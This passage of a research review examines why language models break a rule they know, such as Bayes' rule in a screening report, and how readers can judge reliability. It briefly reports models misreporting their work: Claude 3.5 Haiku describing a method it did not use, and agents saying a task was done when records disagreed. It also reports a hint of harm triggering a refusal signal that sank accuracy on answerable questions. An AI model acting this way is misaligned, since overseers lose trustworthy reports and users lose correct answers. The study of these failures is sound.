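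On one question set, the method needed about four queries per answer, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares a text with many fresh versions of it. But SelfCheckGPT did better on the biographies, scoring 0.92 and 0.90 against 0.86 and 0.85.

Whether a flag is a false alarm can depend on what counts as an error, as one of the paper's failures shows. A model correctly answered that the old State, War, and Navy Building is now the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, but added that it dated from 1952. ConFactCheck flagged the answer because of the date. This counts as a false alarm because the test asked only for the name, even though the date was wrong, since the building was constructed from 1871 to 1888.

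### Finding a conflict inside one document

A reader of a finished report has a different task, which is to find two conflicting statements already in the text. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research from the early 1990s which found that readers often miss contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the two statements are far apart.

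The standard test for software is ContraDoc, a 2024 dataset of 449 documents with a contradiction and 442 without, averaging 37 to 38 sentences each. Each inconsistent document has exactly one conflicting sentence, which was planted. A detector has to determine whether a document contradicts itself and, if so, locate the contradiction.

Tan and colleagues focus on locating the contradiction, since a warning that a document contradicts itself is of little use if nobody can find where. Earlier work counted a model as successful if the conflicting sentence was among those it listed. A model could get a perfect score by listing every sentence in the document, so Tan and colleagues also measure the share of listed sentences that actually conflict. A tool has to succeed at both detecting and locating the contradiction to be useful. If it notices 80% of the inconsistent documents and names the right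 sentence in 80% of those, it leads the reader to the problem in only 64% of cases.

Their method, redact-and-retry, prompts a model for the inconsistent sentences, deletes those from the document and prompts again until the model reports no more. A final query filters all the collected sentences, keeping those that look truly inconsistent. Deleting sentences leaves less text to search, so the model may find something it missed. But if the model lists the correct sentence in a contradicting pair, deleting it removes the conflict, and the wrong sentence then looks consistent.

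They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B on ContraDoc and on a version they built with two conflicting sentences per document. Redact-and-retry was the best method overall at locating the conflicting sentences. No method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. When Llama had to criticise its own verdicts, it raised fewer false alarms but missed many more contradictions.

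Researchers can score software on planted contradictions because they know where the errors are, but planted contradictions may be easier to spot than real ones. *LegalWiz* (2025) argues that existing tests use plainer sentences than real legal documents do. It therefore generates legal-style documents with six types of planted contradiction, some within one document and some between two, and has people check them. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) still draws on ContraDoc to test whether a judge can recognise a self-contradictory document. Because researchers planted the contradictions, none of these datasets can show how often a model writes one unprompted.

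### Counts from long texts by recent models

Few studies have counted the contradictions that current models produce in long texts, and most of those studies use fiction. Fiction is suitable because everything in a story is invented, so later pages can be checked only against earlier ones.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write stories from 2,000 prompts, most of which asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. A checker based on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, then looked for 19 types of consistency error and had to quote both conflicting passages. GPT-5 had the lowest rate at 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every eleven stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520 and MiniMax-M1 had 3.447. For six of the seven error types whose positions the paper reports, the conflicting passages were on average between 23% and 31% of the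 story apart. At that distance in a 9,000-word story, a reader would have to remember a detail for more than 2,000 words to notice the conflict.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Two professional web novelists found about 17% according to the paper's text and 14% according to its table. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because the writers received one dollar per story and got through all 200 in two days. A checker that misses 45% of planted errors will also miss many natural ones.

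*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, September 2026) used 100 of the same prompts and reported much higher error rates. When a model wrote a story of about 10,000 words in one go, the paper's judge found 9.3 errors per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna is about 70 times what Li and colleagues found for the older GPT-5.

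The newer model is very unlikely to contradict itself 70 times as often. Missed errors can't explain the gap either, because with 55% recall and 88% precision, the true number of errors would be only about 1.6 times the number reported. The main difference is more likely the judge, which for Wan and Chen was DeepSeek-V4-Pro with changed instructions. Their own results show how sensitive such a judge is. They had instructed it to report only errors that appear after a marker in the text. Adding the missing marker at the start of 20 stories nearly tripled the number of errors it reported, and a manual check found that about the same proportion were genuine.

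Wan and Chen also planted 120 contradictions in stories of up to 100,000 words. Their judge reported all of them, even when the two statements were about 101,000 words apart, and categorized 119 correctly. A weaker judge had found 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in longer ones.

The judge had high recall but raised many false alarms. The researchers inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict, and the judge flagged 25% of them as the type of contradiction under test and 79% as some kind of error, mostly a shift in style. It also assigned each planted contradiction to about four types on average. Counting each type only once per story lowers the rates to 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of the types, such as abandoned plot threads, are not strictly contradictions. Conflicting quantities were the most common type for both models, at about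 1.6 per 10,000 words.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer texts contradict themselves at a higher rate. Li and colleagues found that errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story, so the rate per page stayed steady. *ConWriter* (2026) also found that the rate does not rise steadily with length for every model. Part of the difficulty is again the judge. When Wan and Chen had a judge read entire stories, it reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000, because it could not list everything in so long a text. A reader who asks a model for "all the contradictions" in a long document should expect an incomplete list too.

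Wan and Chen built a system that updates a list of characters, past events and unresolved plot points after each chapter. It cut reported errors from 9.3 to 6.4 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 8.0 to 6.8 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models could also correct earlier chapters, but they made fewer than three corrections per story on average, even in stories of 100,000 words.

Neither of these two models is among the strongest of late 2026, and a research report differs from a novel. The counts show that recent models still contradict themselves within a single text, but no figure is reliable enough to apply to a business or medical report.

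### Contradictions in written reasoning

A contradiction in the reasoning a model writes out before its answer could serve as an early warning. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) examined such reasoning from eight models on tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence, such as the diagnosis that fits a patient's symptoms. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, split the reasoning into steps and judged, among other things, whether each step contained a contradiction that the reasoning left unresolved.

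Unresolved contradictions were more common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, even in the first steps, before the models had settled on any explanation. No other feature of the reasoning gave such an early sign of failure. Salimi and colleagues made the comparison within each dataset, so differences in difficulty between datasets can't explain the result, but harder cases within a dataset could still produce both more contradictions and more wrong answers. They also looked over samples of the judge's verdicts but did not systematically measure its accuracy, which is a real weakness because the story counts depended heavily on the judge. The result supports treating a contradiction in the working as a reason to check the answer, but it does not show how often an answer with consistent working is right.

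A model may fail to act on a contradiction in its own working. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen 2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model. The researchers took 147 problems that the model had solved, kept its correct steps and replaced the final line with a wrong answer. When asked to answer the problem with this text in view, the model gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. It did so about as often when somebody else had written the steps.

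This contradiction was planted, and the model is tiny by current standards. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on chains of reasoning that contained contradictions. It leaves open whether larger models detect contradictions better, and whether models register a contradiction internally without mentioning it in the answer.

### Errors that involve no contradiction

The detectors that read a whole document look for statements that cannot both be true. The three answers in the screening report do not conflict, so even a perfect contradiction detector would not flag the report unless it also calculated the third answer from the figures given.

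The methods that ask the model again might do better. If the model saw the inputs for programme 3 a second time and answered 27.9%, that would conflict with the 95% in the report. But this check compares two answers to the same question, so it doesn't use the correct answers for programmes 1 and 2. If the model wrote 95% again, the check would miss the error, and Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can consistently repeat false content.

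The story checkers come closest to catching uneven application, because one of the 19 types they look for is a break in a rule the story has established. In an example from Li and colleagues' instructions to their checker, a single major spell exhausts whoever casts it, yet a character later casts three with ease. The checker can find this because the rule is stated in the story. Bayes' rule is never stated in the screening report, so a checker has no rule in the text to compare with the third answer.

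## Why does a model that knows a rule break it a few lines later?

The 95% in the screening report may be a chance error, in which case the model would probably answer 27.9% if asked again. But if something about the case causes the error, the model would answer 95% every time.

Researchers have proposed five causes: random variation between attempts, errors that build on earlier errors, misleading cues in the wording, a set of partial procedures in place of a general rule, and training that changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. Several of these may contribute to the same error. The first two have the best experimental support. The evidence on narrow training effects is mostly about how models behave, not how they apply rules such as Bayes' theorem.

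### Random variation

A model samples its words, so whether it gets a calculation right depends partly on chance. Suppose it has a 10% chance of getting each calculation wrong, independently of the others. Then 27% of reports with three calculations will contain both right and wrong answers (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³), even though the model is equally likely to get each calculation right.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is random in this sense. They gave the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

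error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, or the share of the error that comes from variation between attempts. The table applies these measures to three imaginary models that each answer the question about programme 3 four times, with the correct answer rounded to 28%.

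| Model | Answers (%) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95 | 4,489 | 0 | 4,489 | 0% |
| B | 28, 28, 28, 95 | 44.75 | 280.6 | 841.7 | 1,122.3 | 75% |
| C | 8, 18, 38, 48 | 28 | 0 | 250 | 250 | 100% |

Model B's error is the average squared distance of its answers from 28, which is 67² ÷ 4, or 1,122.3. Its average answer is 16.75 points too high, and subtracting 16.75², or 280.6, from the error leaves a variance of 841.7. Model C has the highest error-incoherence but the smallest error, so a high error-incoherence does not mean that a model makes large errors.

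For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues compare probabilities over the options instead of squared distances, but the split works the same way. Two alternative formulas gave similar results.

The researchers found that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that is random, rises the longer the model reasons. This was true of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Difficulty explains part of the rise, because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the runs on each question with the longer half. The longer runs were about as accurate, but a substantially larger share of their error was random. In programming, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

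Larger models do not necessarily have lower error-incoherence, which is the share of their error that is random. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, this share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. The larger models were still more accurate on the hard questions, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so more of the remaining error was random.

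Averaging several runs, or ensembling, reduces variance but not bias. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs averaged, up to 32. For the imaginary model B, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 841.7 to 210.4 and leave bias² at 280.6, so error-incoherence would fall from 75% to 43%. Larger reasoning budgets also lowered error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

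All these figures measure variation between repeated runs of one task, so they do not show how much three calculations within one report vary. On the multiple-choice exams, each run also had a different random set of worked examples in its prompt, so some of the measured variance comes from the prompt rather than from sampling.

Models can change course even when sampling plays almost no part. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every answer, they asked the model, in a copy of the dialogue, which number it had chosen. At temperature 0, GPT-4o changed its number in 43% of turns. When the options were animals and other things instead of numbers, it changed its choice in 23% of turns.

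The model had probably never settled on a number, because nothing in the dialogue recorded one. The drift stopped being a general problem only when Luo and colleagues put the chosen target into the text. Their experiment tracked drift across dialogue turns, but something similar may happen within a report. A model that writes out Bayes' rule before its first calculation can refer back to it at the third. In the screening report, the model never writes out the rule, so it has to work it out again for each calculation.

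If random variation were the only cause, errors could appear anywhere in an output but would be most common where the right and wrong continuations had similar probabilities. One error would not make the next more likely.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

Even a small, constant error rate makes a mistake likely in a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*^*t*, so it can complete about ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that a small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

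One experiment tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. A model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. In each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added that to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, so they knew how to do the task. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without written reasoning.

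The accuracy of individual turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so a wrong total carried forward doesn't explain the drop. Two plausible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's imitation of its own mistakes.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with a flawless history, so length alone did some harm. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.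 Their explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly is more likely to make a mistake when the history is full of them.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) expresses the idea in a formula. The chance of an error at a step is the chance with a clean history, plus a constant *c* times the sum of the chances at all earlier steps. If the chance with a clean history is always *q*, this gives:

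chance of an error at step *t* ≈ *q* × (1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1)

With *q* at 1% and *c* at 0.1, the chance of an error is 1% at the first step, 2.4% at the tenth and 9.8% at the twenty-fifth. The paper offers the formula as an aid to intuition and does not estimate *c* from data. If some steps are harder than others, the chance may not rise steadily.

Amit and colleagues had models translate long strings of DNA letters by a fixed rule. Across their tasks, models were more accurate near the beginning of an answer than near the end. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, only about half of the later items were right. This link alone does not show that earlier errors cause later ones, since a hard problem or a single skipped letter could also produce it.

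So they edited the model's own answers, changing correct letters to wrong ones or wrong letters to correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. In the DNA task, these edits don't change the correct next letter. Adding errors lowered the chance of a correct letter more than removing errors raised it. The correctness of the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten letters, so early errors can still lower accuracy much later in the answer.

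Length had a separate effect that levelled off quickly, with 95% of the drop occurring within about the first 67 letters. Allowing for whether the earlier letters were correct shrank the estimated drop only from 0.50 to 0.43. Amit and colleagues regard earlier errors as the main cause of later ones, but judging by these figures, length also seems to matter a good deal in its own right.

Some of these errors happen because the model loses its place in the text, not because it breaks the rule. Kutomanov re-examined all of GPT-4o mini's answers in his word-replacement task for lines in which more than half of the words that should have stayed the same had changed. These lines contained a third of all the misfires (replacements that no rule called for) and typically came about 160 lines before his earlier method had detected that the answer was breaking down. Many of these misfires were probably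 correct for a different line of the text. In all seven models he tested, the odds of losing the place were at least 100 times higher when the model had to replace every word than when it had to replace very few.

Earlier errors also affect what kind of error comes next. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in their input. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new reasoning tended to have the same structure as the failed attempt. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own recognition of the error removed the effect. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to catch their own mistakes often repeated a mistake right after catching it.

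Being good at a task protects some models more than others from the effect of wrong answers earlier in a conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without wrong answers in the earlier turns. A model's accuracy on a problem without the wrong answers predicted its accuracy with them well for Gemini 2.5 Pro (a correlation of 0.73), less well for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52), and poorly for GPT-4.1 (0.13).

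Models sometimes recover from an error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 study, researchers altered one step of a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error as it went in 27% of the continuations. Some of the other 73% still reached the right answer, because a model could also ignore the altered step.

Reasoning before each answer can remove the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting earlier turns helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. The difference from Cheng and colleagues' results may depend on whether a model starts each item afresh or builds on the text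 of a failed attempt.

Reasoning models can also carry out long procedures. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length alone is therefore unlikely to make a current model fail within three short calculations.

If accumulated error is the cause, mistakes should become more common later in a text, cluster together, and resemble earlier ones. It can't explain the 95% in the screening report, because both calculations before it were correct. It would explain why the model might also give the sensitivity as its answer for a fourth and a fifth programme.

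### Misleading cues in the wording

A model's accuracy can depend on features of a case that are irrelevant to the rule, such as how familiar the wording or the answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) traced this to models being trained to predict likely text, which should make them more accurate when the correct answer is likely text.

One test used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words but 13% when it was an improbable one, even though the rule was the same. McCoy and colleagues later found the same tendency in o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, although o1 was more accurate overall. These tests compared answers to separate queries, not parts of the same output.

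Familiarity may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 was far less consistent when it put ancient dates in order than when it ordered recent ones.

In the screening report, programme 1 uses the figures from a well-known teaching example about breast cancer screening, so a model could reproduce "about 9%" from memory. In programme 3, the sensitivity of 95% and the false-positive rate of 5% fit the everyday phrase "95% accurate", which could lead a model to answer 95%. In both cases the model may be giving the most familiar continuation, which is right for programme 1 and wrong for programme 3.

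A cue can also stop a model from giving an answer it can otherwise produce. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test with 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement that the user intended harm did not change the right answers, but accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

The team then looked inside the model for the cause. Some internal signals responded to the mention of harm and combined with a signal associated with refusing requests, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Turning down the refusal signal alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the experiment tested the effect of a hint of danger rather than unfamiliar wording. But it shows that a model can fail a question because of the surrounding text even when it has what it needs to answer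 correctly.

If cues cause the errors, each error should stay with its case wherever the case appears in the report. Moving programme 3 to the top would move the error there too, unless the other calculations influence it.

### A patchwork of partial procedures

A model that can state a rule perfectly may have no single procedure for applying it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and other models do simple sums in one step. It found many small components that each respond to a pattern in the numbers, such as a number within a certain range, and make certain answers more likely. No component carries out addition as a whole. The model usually answers correctly because many of these heuristics favour the correct answer at once.

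Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another determines that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1, which is not how it calculated the sum. A gap of this kind would help explain the potemkin experiments, where a model's correct definition of a concept did little to predict how it would use the concept.

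A patchwork of heuristics works well where many overlap and fails where few apply. The uneven results in Mondorf and colleagues' puzzle experiments are consistent with this. For Bayes' rule, a model might have learned that a rare disease and a mediocre test give a low probability. Programmes 1 and 2 would fit that pattern, but the apparently excellent test in programme 3 might activate a different heuristic.

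Applying the two studies to the screening report is speculative. They cover sums that a model does in a single step, and a model that writes out every step of Bayes' rule relies much less on partial procedures. These procedures are therefore more likely to cause errors in a table that gives only results than in a worked calculation.

If a model has no procedure that covers some cases, its errors should depend on the inputs. It will tend to fail again on the same inputs and on similar ones, but succeed on inputs elsewhere in the range. To a reader, these errors look much like those caused by a misleading cue, but in that case the model has a working procedure and fails to use it.

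### Training that changes behaviour only in narrow contexts

Developers train models to follow rules of conduct, such as admitting uncertainty or not flattering the user. This training covers a limited set of situations, and a model can learn to follow the rule only in similar ones. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". He also writes that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

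In a small, well-controlled experiment, Wu and colleagues inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models did not get significantly better even at simple tasks. They were much worse at correcting their own errors than the artificial ones, although the artificial errors covered most of the types that the models made.

Improvements from training can generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked with.

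If narrow training is the cause, errors should appear where the kind of text changes. A model might state its uncertainty carefully in the paragraphs of a report and drop it in the summary table, because its training examples were mostly conversations. None of these three sources tested that prediction within a single document. Narrow training is less likely to explain errors with a rule like Bayes', which models learn from a vast range of texts, than errors with a rule of conduct that developers add late.

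### Which causes can a reader tell apart?

A reader can tell little from a finished report about why the model broke the rule. A long run of similar errors after a first mistake suggests accumulated error, or a model that has lost its place. A single wrong answer among three could have any cause except accumulated error.

A reader who can query the model again can learn more. The table lists three tests for programme 3, ordered by how much each one changes.

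| Test | If the answer is now correct | If the answer still ignores Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the third answer and generate it again several times from the same text | Random variation is likely | Something in the text or the model favours the error |
| Ask about programme 3 alone in a new query | The rest of the report probably interfered | The model probably mishandles this case |
| Ask again with a false-positive rate of 6%, for which the correct answer is 24.4% | The original numbers were a misleading cue or fell into a gap between procedures | The fault extends beyond those numbers |

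A few repetitions make the first test informative. If the model writes 95% in ten out of ten new attempts, its chance of doing so is very probably above 74%, because at 74% ten in a row would happen only about one time in twenty (0.74^10). If the model reasoned before it answered, the new attempts have to redo the reasoning, since the slip may have happened there.

The second test is harder to interpret because a new query removes the other two calculations but also shortens the text and usually changes the wording, and either of those changes could affect the answer.

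The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are a poor substitute for these tests. Amit and colleagues measured how often a model was more confident in a correct item than in an incorrect one from the same output. Guessing would score 0.5, and many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made confidence a worse guide to which were right, lowering scores of this kind by 23.3%. A model's low confidence in the third answer would therefore be weak evidence that the error was due to chance.

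Repeated queries also cannot distinguish between a misleading cue, a missing procedure and narrow training, because all three make the same kind of case fail repeatedly. Telling them apart requires access to the model's internals or knowledge of what the training contained, and the health authority reading the screening report has neither. Anthropic's researchers had access to Haiku's internals and used it to trace the model's errors to a single refusal signal.

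## How much does one correct application say about the next?

Someone who checks programme 1 in the screening report and finds that 9.2% is correct has verified one calculation. To predict whether the next will be correct, they have to estimate how often the model gets such calculations right, and a single answer is weak evidence of that rate. How much it tells them depends on what they already believe about how success rates vary between systems. If systems either master Bayes' rule or lack it, one correct answer is almost enough to show that this model has mastered it. If every system gets the rule right about half the time, the next answer is as uncertain as it was before the check.

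### The inference in numbers

A Beta distribution can express what a reader believes about a success rate before seeing any work. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which behave like counts of successes and failures already seen. The expected success rate is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), and each new success adds one to *a*. If the two parameters start out equal, the expected rate is 0.5, and one success moves it to:

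expected rate after one success = (*a* + 1) ÷ (2*a* + 1)

With *a* = 0.1, about 41% of systems succeed less than 10% of the time, and another 41% succeed more than 90% of the time. One success raises the expected success rate to 1.1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.92. With *a* = 5, 96% of systems have success rates between 20% and 80%, and one success raises the expected rate only to 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55.

A class of students is more like the population with *a* = 0.1 because, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue, people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Models may misunderstand it in more ways, so the same correct answer can be good evidence about a student but weak evidence about a model.

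The puzzle experiments of Mondorf and colleagues, which used separate queries, roughly show where a recent model falls between these extremes. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but it got all ten right in only 23.2% of the puzzles. If its success rate had been the same for every puzzle, it would have got all ten right in about 1% of them (0.635^10). If it had either mastered or missed each rule completely, it would have done so in 63.5%.

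A Beta distribution with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.55 comes close to the results. It predicts that all ten grids will be right in 23% of puzzles and at least one will be right in 94%, compared with 93.2% in the experiment. On this estimate, one correct grid raises the expected success rate on the next grid of the same puzzle from 63.5% to 78%, and nine correct grids raise it to 95%. A correct application was therefore evidence about the next, but much weaker evidence than it would be in a population where most members either have the skill or lack it.

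A starting point of 50% is too low for a strong model on a familiar rule. Suppose the average rate is 90%. If systems mostly have the skill or lack it (*a* = 0.18, *b* = 0.02), one success raises the expected rate to 98%, while one failure lowers it to 15%. If most systems are close to the average (*a* = 9, *b* = 1), one success raises it to 91% and one failure lowers it to 82%. In both cases, the failure changes the estimate far more than the success because the reader already expected a success.

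### What a nearby failure adds

The table returns to the populations that start at 0.50 and shows the expected success rate on the next application.

| Applications checked so far | Systems mostly have or lack the skill (*a* = 0.1) | Systems of middling reliability (*a* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One correct | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Two correct | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
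| Two correct, one wrong | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The screening report matches the last row. Its wrong answer lowers a reader's expectation most, from 0.95 to 0.66, where the two correct answers had been most convincing. A reader who expected middling reliability all along has little reason to change that expectation.

One success and one failure bring the expected rate back to 0.50, but the reader's beliefs have changed. With *a* = 0.1, the reader began by thinking that the system was almost always right or almost always wrong. The two results rule out "always right" and "never right" and leave nearly every rate in between about equally likely, so the reader has to check more cases to estimate the rate. The next success raises the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.66, whereas a first success would have raised it to 0.92.

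These calculations treat the cases as interchangeable, which they may not be. If the model wrote 95% because of something in the wording of programme 3, the reader should lower their expectations most for programmes with similar wording. If errors make later errors more likely, the reader should trust the parts after the failure less than the parts before it.

### Twenty applications in a row

If a model applies a rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of applying the rule correctly 20 times in a row (0.95^20). That chance is 82% at 99% accuracy and 98% at 99.9%.

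If systems average 95% but most either have the skill or lack it (*a* = 0.19, *b* = 0.01), they would get all 20 right about 92% of the time, because the few systems that lack the skill would make nearly all the errors.

A long run of correct applications also justifies less confidence in another long run than it might seem to. Suppose a reader starts with every success rate equally likely (*a* = *b* = 1) and then sees 20 correct applications. The chance that the next one is correct is 21 ÷ 22, or 95%. But the chance that the next 20 are all correct is only 21 ÷ 41, or 51%, because the reader can't yet tell whether the system is right 95% of the time or 99.9% of the time.

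Some developers now test directly for long runs of success. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which checks the records an AI agent leaves behind instead of the agent's account of what it did. ThinkingBox then tests whether the agent can do the task twenty times in a row.

### Does one failure show that the model lacks the concept?

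A defender of the model could accept all these sums and still say that it understands Bayes' rule, since people who understand a rule also break it. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", but limits on things such as attention or working memory get in the way. By contrast, someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

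Firestone argues that comparisons between humans and machines have neglected the difference between lacking a capacity and failing to show it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands. When they watch puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. Machines also have limits, such as the form in which they receive an image or the list of labels they must choose from, so a strange error may reflect one of those limits rather than a missing capacity.

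By this argument, the model is unlikely to have got 9.2% and 29.6% in the screening report by luck, so it must have some method for getting such answers. The 95% shows only that the model did not use that method for programme 3.

This defence could excuse any error, so it needs a test. Firestone's approach is to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure remains. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the capacity. An equivalent test for programme 3 would give the model the formula and room to write out the sum. If it still answered 95%, the defence would be much weaker.

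The correct answers and the error are both performance, and neither settles whether the model is competent. Firestone notes that a machine can perform as well as a person for different underlying reasons. The model may have remembered the answer to programme 1. Programme 2 is better evidence of competence because its numbers are less familiar.

Someone who uses the report relies on the model's performance. If a healthy person tests positive in programme 3 and is told they are almost certainly ill, it makes no difference to them whether the model could have worked out the correct figure of 27.9%. Firestone writes about how to compare minds, and a system can have the competence he describes and still be unfit for a particular job.

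Whether the model is competent does matter to someone deciding how to fix the report. If it has a sound procedure but failed to use it, trying again or asking it to show its working may produce the right answer. If it has no sound procedure, repeating the request will mostly produce the same error, and the authority needs a calculator or a person who knows the rule.

### Slips and mistakes

Researchers who study human error make a related distinction between slips and mistakes. In a slip, someone has the right plan but does something else, like a nurse who means to write 10 mg and writes 100 mg. The slip doesn't make the nurse less competent. In a mistake, someone carries out their plan correctly, but the plan is wrong because of a gap in their competence, like a nurse who believes that 100 mg is the right dose.

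A model has no plan that a reader can inspect, but its written working can serve as a rough substitute. If the model divides 0.019 by 0.068 in its working for programme 3 and then puts 95% in the table, the error looks like a slip. If it writes that a test with 95% sensitivity is right about 95% of positive results, the error looks like a mistake. The screening report contains no working, so a reader can't tell whether the error was a slip or a mistake. Even written working may not describe how the model reached its answer, as Anthropic found with simple addition.

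Asking the model again only partly helps to distinguish a slip from a mistake. An error that disappears on most new attempts was probably a slip. But an error that keeps coming back could be either, because people repeat slips when a habit is strong, as when someone who has moved house keeps driving to the old address. Similarly, a familiar phrase such as "95% accurate" could repeatedly trigger an error in a model that can apply Bayes' rule elsewhere.

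After a mistake, the reader can look for the other cases to which the wrong belief applies, since all of them are suspect. A slip doesn't show where other errors might be, so the reader can only revise their estimate of how often slips occur and check a sample of the remaining cases.

### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

An average score can't show whether a system fails on the same cases every time or on different ones each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper first released in February 2026, set out to measure this for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

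- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm that does.

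Twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

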